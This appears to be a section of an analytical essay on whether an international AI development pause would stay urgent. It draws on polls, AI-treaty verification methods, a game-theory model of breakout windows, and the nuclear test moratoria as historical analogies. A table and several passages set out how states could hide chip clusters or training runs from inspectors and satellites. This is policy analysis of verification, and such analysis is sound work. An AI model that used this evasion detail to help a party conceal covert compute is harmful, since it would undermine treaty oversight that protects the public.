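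A pause would affect these causes differently. Amodei's essay was about the speed of progress, so nobody could write it about models that had stopped improving. Researchers could still warn about what might follow the pause, but they would have no new system to cite as evidence. The hack and the attempted misuse involved systems that would still exist, so similar incidents could happen in the fourth year of a pause, though they would probably shock people less by then. They would also draw attention to the security of existing models. A minister might sensibly respond to a second Hugging Face hack with stricter rules for running agents, and never ask what the chips in the same data centre could train.

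Polls show no sign of a jump in concern about the speed of AI development after the alarm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed on September 24–28 thought AI was developing too quickly. In February, the figure was 63 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two results are hard to compare because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while hardly anyone was undecided in the later poll. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure would be 75 percent.

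Other polls from that month did find that worry had grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported this as the headline finding of a survey on September 18–21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same for Britain in the week of the warnings.

Even if attention to AI rose, it did not become voters' top priority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were in the lead. On the eve of the vote, seven weeks after several of the people building AI had asked to slow it down, EconoTimes cited a survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

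### Worry about jobs, bills and misuse

Attention to AI is spread over several fears, some of which would outlast a pause more easily than others. Worry about jobs has been growing. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, while general concern barely moved. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

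These fears might well keep growing during a pause, since firms would go on adopting existing models. But a government could respond to them with retraining, taxes on automation or limits on what employers may automate, all without addressing the overhang.

Fear of extinction is closer to what the argument requires, and it isn't rare. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which is already possible with existing models.

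Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. A pause of several years will probably have to survive a change of government, and the concern may not carry over to the new government if only one side shares it.

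The public cares much less about rivalry with China than about control of AI or jobs, though the argument relies on that rivalry to keep people worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said it about competing with China. Suspicion of a rival may still influence officials.

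No pollster has had a reason to ask about overhang, since no pause exists. The closest evidence is that 8 in 10 people want AI kept under human control. This suggests that many people would care about a growing overhang if somebody explained it, and those who already worry about AI for other reasons might be quicker to listen. But their concern would depend on somebody else raising the issue, and almost nobody raises it unprompted in Gallup's open question.

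### Two imagined pauses

How much the public sees also depends on what AI is still allowed to do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human expert, from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving, but more slowly, until the mid-2030s, when a pause holds it at about the level of the best human experts.

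The public would keep paying attention to AI under Plan A, because life would change enormously anyway. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and countries cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. Robots build the new apartment blocks. In a line from the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment under the launch post, both presidential candidates keep getting asked what they will do about AI.

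People might still lose their sense of urgency. Kokotajlo expects political factions to collapse and re-form around new questions, and an election seems likelier to be about the size of the dividend than the number of chips. Meanwhile, chips would keep piling up. Kokotajlo estimates that if the agreement collapsed, developers would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it. By 2037, voters would have lived for years with very capable AI that had made everyone richer, and they could easily conclude that the next step would be safe too. Plan A's rules would make AI research public and have new data centres destroyed if the deal broke down, so the plan doesn't rely on voters to remember the danger.

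The same reader doubts that politicians would accept the premise. The reader argues that most of them see AI and China as separate issues, and that China's importance as a challenge doesn't seem to shape much of current American policy. If that's right, even a government surrounded by AI might not connect its own growing stock of chips with what a rival could do.

A full shutdown would halt training, research and chip production, and leave only existing models in use. People would have less to notice, though still something. Kokotajlo argues that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still transform society over 20 years, on about the scale of the internet. But people got used to the internet gradually, and Gallup's category for computers and technology, which would presumably include it, rarely reaches 1 percent, so even a society-wide change can be hardly anyone's main worry if it happens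 slowly.

According to Elmore's post, once a norm has shifted, people forget that they ever thought otherwise and the new position feels obvious. Elmore hopes this will happen with pausing AI. If everyone took a ban for granted, it could be very stable, but few people would see a need to prepare for its end. Forgetting would do less damage under a full shutdown than under Plan A, because so little would be building up.

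## How suspicion of a rival changes over time

Officials who watch a particular rival might keep thinking about a pause even if the public stopped. Their suspicion depends on how likely they think it is that the rival has a secret project, and on how much such a project could achieve before they noticed it. Years of clean inspections should make a secret project seem less likely. But even if everyone complies, more chips and better algorithms can increase what a secret project could achieve. So an official could think cheating half as likely as at the start of the pause and still have good reason to worry more.

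### What inspectors can and cannot find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking that states use their declared chips as they say they do and checking that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. The paper describes six ways of overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. States could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation, but cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers had made a lot more progress on them.

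In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect most methods to need years of development, but note that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often work without these methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Money doesn't look like the main obstacle. In the summary of Plan A by Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification hardware costs less than ten billion dollars and adds perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

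The prospects depend on how a state cheats:

| Way of cheating | What could reveal it | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A banned training run in a declared data centre | Resident inspectors, cameras, power and network sensors, repeating declared work | High with full access |
| Diverting newly made chips | Tracking chips from the factory | High while only a few firms can make them |
| A hidden site with 100,000 chips | Satellites, power records, sales records, informants | Fairly high, but no guarantee |
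| A hidden site with 10,000 chips | The same | Fairly high if nobody disguises it |
| A hidden site with 1,000 chips or fewer | Mainly informants and sales records | Low |
| One training run spread over many small sites | Chip tracking, limits on connections between sites | Uncertain |
| Small experiments on new algorithms | Informants, code reviews at declared companies | Very low at undeclared sites |

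The figures for hidden sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how small a data centre has to be for satellites to miss it. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is usual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for classifying satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that level.

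Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced.

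Smuggling shows how inaccurate such counts can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Those chips wouldn't necessarily stay hidden under a treaty, because China could declare them, but American officials would remember how many had got past them.

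A site barely large enough for satellites to find is large compared with the limits in some proposals. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the lower rate, a site with 10,000 of them would need about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow in one training run. In a year, it could perform more than a hundred times as many. The site would still be tiny by industry standards, with less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

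#### Secret research

Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help enforce a ban on research, including code reviews, search warrants and sting operations. Roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed no more than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

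But the bigger experiments that show whether an idea works at scale are easier to detect. Secret researchers would also be tempted to use the large declared data centres, where inspectors could check training code for undisclosed methods. This makes a research ban more enforceable than the eight-chip figure suggests, provided there are no large hidden sites. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

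Whistleblowers may be the best defence against secret projects. Scher's proposed template is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But whistleblowing only works if a project has enough people that one of them might talk. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project needs chips and very few people. A pause that began after that point would lose much of the benefit of whistleblowing, its best-tested method of verification.

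#### Why old limits stop working

Detection also gets harder as algorithms improve, because the same capability takes fewer chips. Carlsmith works through an example in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would then reach the leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower during a pause. At the eight-month rate, though, a breakout that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need only 10,000 after a little over two years, which would move it down a row in the table of ways to cheat.

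Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of verification do. Tracking new chips remains feasible for longer because so few companies can make them. If that tracking works, no new chips can reach a secret site, so inspectors have to find hidden chips only once, at the start. The number of hidden chips would then stay the same or fall as they wore out, but each one could do more as algorithms improved.

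Rodriguez and Cox report the more reassuring view that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That argument is good while the open projects are advancing, but during the part of Plan A when they stop, the covert project would only have to catch up to a fixed level. If states dismantled their chips instead of monitoring them, a modest hidden site could even be the largest in the world.

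### How the time to respond shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how quickly a secret project could overtake a paused leader. In the scenario, two countries agree to stop training stronger systems and doing capability research for 36 months, but keep adding chips. The follower is six months behind. Before the pause, its own research adds an amount *a* each month, and diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap *G*.

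Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly continues. In the simplest version, where *a* is constant, the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month. If it starts at G₀, then after t months

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

and it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower about six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. That implies a u of about 3.9, so diffusion supplies roughly 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

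In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that began in month 12 would face the same gap with twice the research capacity, which halves u. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months, and about 5.1 months for a project that began in month 24. Gan's full model also lets research accelerate during the catch-up itself. In that version, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

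The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. Inspectors who reliably found secret projects within ten months would be fast enough when the treaty began, but a year later they would find them after the follower had overtaken the leader.

### How much monitoring the agreement needs

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to comply. Each has four possible outcomes, with these values in the main example:

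| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer joint restraint (a payoff of 2.5) to a race (1.0), but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring changes that by making it likely that a cheat gets caught in time. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret project, and w the response window in months. The chance that a project stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw). If the leader catches it, the leader restarts and both countries end up in a race, worth 1.0. Compliance is therefore at least as good as cheating when

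2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

This is the deterrence bound, and it rises as the window shrinks. There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, and each unit of monitoring costs each country 27 on the same scale, so neither will accept more than

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

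| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of complying, after monitoring costs | Worth more than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

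The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If the price halves, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement can hold until month 31.8. It doesn't fail even then. From that date, less of the 36-month pause remains than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader restarts on schedule first and the game no longer applies. If the price doubles, the critical window is 13.79 months, longer than the 12 available at the start, so the countries never reach an agreement. Slow responses matter too. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, month 18.9 becomes month 10.9. (A shared commitment to safety research would push the date back.)

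In this model, monitoring can deter cheating and still miss most secret projects. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret project has only a 32 percent chance of being caught within the window, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Reducing a cheater's chance of success from 68 percent to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. An agreement could therefore be stable by Gan's test while intelligence officials on both sides truthfully reported that they would probably miss a breakout.

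### Why near-equal rivals have less time

The window lasts 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind, because it makes slow progress on its own. At the same capability and date, its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's full speed, and it depends on diffusion for most of its early progress.

A stronger follower, with as much compute as the leader, would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months through its own research alone. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could never start at the baseline price of monitoring, though it could at least begin at half that price. The follower's window would also shrink faster during a pause, because its own research grows with compute and diffusion doesn't.

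If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring deters it. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheat would need for a decisive advantage. If the lead needed is six months of full-speed progress, the agreement can't start. If it is 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

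How long the agreement lasts also depends on what each country expects from an open race. In the main example, each expects half the control over the outcome, and the last workable date is month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from restraint and has more reason to cheat, so the date falls to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. If the leader expects only 45 percent, the follower gains more from restraint, and the agreement can hold until month 25.7. So a leader that wants a durable agreement is better off with a follower that has little compute but good prospects in an open race.

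Gan also finds that halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. This suggests a tension in Plan A's rule that AI research should be public, because openness should make cheating easier to detect but would also help a cheat to catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the model, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The game also assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10 percent if both comply, while in the scenario behind it the figures are 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause.

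With the scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart development. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, until the threat becomes believable at month 6.1. The shrinking window ends the agreement at month 10.4. In a third version, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, restraint is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

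The definition of a successful breakout matters just as much. In the model, a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the model's most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because it is so much faster once it restarts. A government that cared only about who finished first would have little to fear from that follower. The follower's temporary lead matters if the follower could use it, for example to attack or coerce the leader before the leader recovered.

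The assumed growth in compute also looks high. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, but Epoch AI finds that the capacity of chips sold has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. In the simple formula, the window would take about 50% longer to shrink by any given amount at the lower rate. If the pause also stopped chip production, compute would stop growing and so would this source of pressure. A training cap that left research legal could make the pressure grow faster, because a secret project would start with better algorithms as well as more chips.

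Gan's governments also never receive false alarms. Real inspectors would sometimes have to report an unexplained power line or a missing batch of chips without knowing what it meant. A few such reports could make a government more suspicious of a rival that had complied throughout.

The main result still holds. Catch-up time falls during the pause in every version that starts with any. The date at which this decline breaks an agreement is much less certain, and month 18.9 is meant as an illustration rather than a forecast.

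The model has no variable for attention, fear or political will, so any conclusion about urgency is an inference. One reason to infer that a pause would stay urgent is that the monitoring needed roughly doubles in two years, from 0.0319 to 0.0667. Inspectorates would have to keep asking for more money and access, and explaining to officials why they needed it. These requests would be a more dependable reminder than news stories. But governments might not calculate a response window at all, or might get used to annual warnings that it had shrunk. In the model, nobody cheats while the agreement holds, although the harm that cheating could do grows. Officials might reasonably find that less alarming than evidence of an actual project.

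### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Carlsmith doubts that rivalry over AI has to be a prisoner's dilemma. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each state would prefer restraint if its rival were restrained, and would prefer to rush only if its rival were rushing.

In Carlsmith's example, a state that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes in which humanity survives. Suppose a state values a world order under its own control at 1, one under its rival's control at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, suppose each has an even chance of finishing first. The state's expected values are then:

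| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| State rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A state does better to hold back if its rival also holds back, and to rush otherwise, so it should hold back as long as it thinks there is at least a 46 percent chance that its rival will. Suspicion can grow for years without affecting that choice, and then a small increase can reverse it. Carlsmith warns that suspicion can be self-fulfilling, since a government that assumes its rival will cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

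Trust has no such effect in Gan's game. A country that is certain its rival will comply gets 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so reassurance alone gives it no reason to comply. The main difference is the risk that a lone breakout ends in catastrophe, which Gan puts at 20 percent and Carlsmith at 50 percent. With everything else in Gan's game unchanged, a risk above 34 percent would make cheating on a compliant rival worth less than 2.5, and the game would become a stag hunt.

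Both descriptions could be right about different kinds of cheating. Secretly building superintelligence might be so dangerous that no sensible government would want to attempt it alone. A smaller advance, just past the level where the pause stopped development, would carry less risk and could still give a military advantage. Suspicion of this smaller kind of cheating is harder to calm, because officials can't argue that it would be too dangerous for the rival to try.

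A state's view of its rival also affects whether it holds back. If the state in the table valued its rival's victory at 0, the same as extinction, and a shared order at 0.5, holding back together would be worth 0.45 and rushing alone would still be worth 0.50, so the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also assumes a state that considers its rival's decisive military advantage as bad as losing control of AI, but argues that restraint is still the better choice if the rival is restrained. The two results are compatible if the state likes the existing balance of power. In the example, restraint becomes worthwhile again if the state values a shared order above about 0.56.

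Monitoring connects the two accounts. With enough of it, Gan's countries are in a stag hunt, in which each does best by complying if the other complies, but a race remains a stable outcome if each expects the other to cheat. Before month 18.9, the countries can sustain that much monitoring, and their beliefs about each other decide whether the agreement survives. After that, they can't, and goodwill isn't enough to preserve the agreement.

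*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the type of game depends on how bad states believe a loss of control would be. If they think it would be extremely bad, both pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, they may face a problem of trust, or a leader may pause while the follower races. If they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. A close contest is dangerous in both this model and Gan's, here because it tempts states to cut corners and in Gan's because it shortens the time to respond.

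Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly perceive the danger, citing expert warnings and opinion polls. A long pause could reverse that trend. If nothing went wrong for several years, ministers might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, while their intelligence agencies still warned that a rival could break out within months. In this model, that combination moves states towards a race.

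## Nuclear test moratoria as paused races

The United States has twice stopped testing nuclear weapons while suspecting its rivals of cheating. The first halt, with the Soviet Union, began in November 1958 and lasted 34 months, until the Soviets resumed testing. The busiest year of testing in history followed. The second American halt began in September 1992 and has lasted 34 years, although American officials have repeatedly accused Russia and China of testing in secret.

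Both moratoria stopped only test explosions. Governments kept designing and building warheads, so the closest AI equivalent is a cap on training that leaves research and chip production legal.

### How the first halt began

American officials studied how the Soviet Union might cheat on a nuclear test halt before one had begun. The Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing (1958) sent its report to the White House on March 27, with appendices on how a state could conceal underground tests and how a moratorium would affect Soviet weapons. Four days later, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, declared that it would stop if the United States and Britain did the same. They didn't stop at once, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American cooperation with rivals, describes seven months of hurried tests before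 the halt took hold.

That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty talks would open. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before that date. The Soviet Union, which had also resumed testing, set off its last two explosions on November 1 and 3.

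| Tests | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two main rivals more than doubled their testing in the year the halt began. (Published counts differ by a few tests in some years.) AI developers who expected a training cap would have the same reason to start their largest runs before it took effect.

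### Detection, suspicion and Project Vela

Confidence in the Geneva network lasted a few months. In January 1959, American officials presented data from the latest underground tests in Nevada, which implied that the network would be unable to distinguish many more earthquakes from explosions than the experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In theory, this method, called decoupling, could make an explosion look up to 300 times smaller. American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine that winter and confirmed that decoupling worked.

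Research on verification had therefore made cheating look easier. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller argued that the United States shouldn't rely on a halt it couldn't check. Eisenhower's science advisers wanted a treaty and doubted that small hidden tests would upset the military balance. The Soviet government saw the new data as an excuse to demand more inspectors, who it thought might be spies.

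The dispute also led to funding for detection. A panel led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large seismology research programme, and in September 1959 the Defense Department assigned the work to its new research agency. The programme, Project Vela, had one branch for detecting underground tests, another for detecting high-altitude tests from the ground, and a third for satellites that would detect tests in space. It paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standardised seismograph stations, whose records later helped geologists confirm that continents move.

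Vela came too late to help the moratorium. Its first satellites went up on October 17, 1963, two years after the halt collapsed. The programme didn't try decoupling a nuclear explosion until 1966, when it set off a 380-ton blast in a cavity left by an earlier test. The cavity made the seismic signal about 70 times smaller.

During the moratorium, the weapons laboratories kept designing warheads that they couldn't test. Between January 1960 and August 1961, Los Alamos also secretly carried out about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments to make sure that an accident couldn't set off a full nuclear explosion. Each used a warhead's conventional explosives with so little nuclear material that the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive. The government didn't count these experiments as tests. Because the moratorium didn't define exactly what it banned, each side could do work that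 the other might have called cheating. Experiments of this kind would violate the present test-ban treaty under the definition in a brief by VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre. The United States now accuses Russia of similar experiments.

The halt also had no firm legal basis. When Eisenhower's one-year offer ran out, he extended it to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. Early in 1960 the two sides came close to a deal that would ban all but the smaller underground tests and set up joint research on how to detect the smaller ones. The talks never recovered after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

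France joined neither the halt nor the talks. It carried out its first test in the Algerian desert on February 13, 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France, a NATO member, was testing for the whole alliance, but both superpowers tolerated the French tests for well over a year. They could probably do so safely because France was so far behind. In an AI pause, an outsider close to the frontier would be much harder to tolerate.

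In the summer of 1961, President Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviet Union was cheating and whether the United States needed to test. The panel found that secret tests were possible but that nobody had evidence of any, and that there was no urgent technical reason to resume testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium. By its third year, suspicion of Soviet cheating had led to a research programme and a lobby for new tests, but neither president had resumed testing.

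### Who was ready in September 1961

Khrushchev told Soviet weapons designers on July 10, 1961, that testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The government announced the decision on August 30 and set off the first explosion two days later. By November 4 it had carried out 59 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever.

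On August 16, two weeks before the announcement, the US Air Force had disbanded the unit that supported its atmospheric tests. Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and the first took place ten days later, so the United States had kept some ability to resume. But it carried out only ten tests that year, most of them small, and took until April 25, 1962, to start a new atmospheric series.

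The difference arose partly because the Soviet Union chose when to resume. It could prepare for tests it had already decided on, while American officials had to stay ready without knowing whether they would test again. Kennedy said in March 1962 that an open society could not keep its best scientists preparing indefinitely for an experiment that might not happen. He also promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

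The lists of tests that Russia later published show no Soviet explosions between November 1958 and September 1961, although American officials had spent those three years worrying about secret ones. The Soviet advantage came from secret preparation, which seismographs couldn't detect and the halt didn't forbid. Under a training cap, a state could likewise assemble chips, data and untested methods without breaking any rule. Inspectors who searched only for banned training runs might find none before the state left the agreement.

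The halt in testing ended because of a political conflict, not because the build-up of untested designs had become unbearable. Khrushchev decided to resume testing after a bad summit with Kennedy in Vienna and during the crisis over Berlin, a month before the Wall went up. He used the French tests as a justification, but France had already been testing for a year and a half. A pause on AI could likewise fail over a dispute unrelated to AI.

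The burst of tests after the moratorium looks a little like the release of an overhang. At their 1957 pace, the two superpowers would have carried out 192 tests from 1959 to 1962. They carried out 244, all in the last 16 months of that period. Laboratories had a backlog of designs to try, and each side was responding to the other and hurrying in case a new ban came. Heninger could not find an example of a technology jumping back to its old trend, and this is not quite one, because the number of tests is a poor measure of how much the warheads improved.

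### What the 1963 treaty left out

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped revive the talks, but underground tests remained the obstacle. According to an official American history held by the LBJ Library (2025), the United States believed that seismic signals alone could not identify many underground events and wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year. The Soviet Union maintained that national means of detection were enough. By early 1963, the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviets had offered up to three.

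The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests because they couldn't agree on verification. They met in Moscow on July 15, 1963, and on August 5 signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where existing equipment could detect most tests. The treaty largely ended radioactive fallout from American and Soviet testing, but the two countries continued their race with underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judges that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

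In return for supporting the treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection. Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The government thus paid for both verification and readiness to resume because it remembered September 1961. The readiness programme maintained aircraft, instruments and trained crews for atmospheric tests, but the country never used them for that purpose again.

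Suspicion again led to verification in the 1980s. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still held up in the US Senate under Reagan because of arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988, each side let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion directly. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

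### Replacing tests after 1992

The United States set off its last nuclear explosion, Divider, on September 23, 1992. Early the next month, Congress imposed a nine-month halt. Kimball (2026), director of the advocacy group Arms Control Association, recalls in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* that a joint test with Britain was almost ready at the time but never took place. The law allowed a few more tests before a permanent stop in 1996, but President Clinton extended the halt and conducted none.

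The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, and China last tested one in July 1996. That September, countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. The treaty has never formally taken effect because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since the signing began.

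Clinton supported a complete ban on condition that the laboratories got another way to judge whether ageing warheads would work. The resulting programme is called stockpile stewardship. Engineers take a sample of warheads apart each year and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. In subcritical experiments, scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Giant lasers reproduce some of the temperatures and pressures inside an explosion. Computer models combine these measurements with the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. The heads of the laboratories report to the president every year on whether testing is necessary.

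*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026) shows what this now costs. Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, asked Congress for $4.6 billion for research and engineering in fiscal year 2027. That included $1.5 billion for experiments and assessment, $914 million for fusion and $910 million for simulation. In April 2025, the main laser facility delivered 2.08 megajoules of energy to a fuel target, which released 8.6 megajoules. The agency's newest supercomputer can perform 1.8 quintillion calculations a second, nearly two million times as many as the programme's first big machine could in 1996.

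The inputs to warhead design have therefore improved greatly during the halt, as chips and algorithms would during an AI pause. But better simulation made nuclear tests less necessary by giving the laboratories some of the knowledge they used to get from explosions, whereas better chips and algorithms would make the forbidden training runs more valuable. Since 1992, growing inputs have reduced the pressure to resume nuclear testing, so this case can't support the claim that growing inputs keep a pause urgent.

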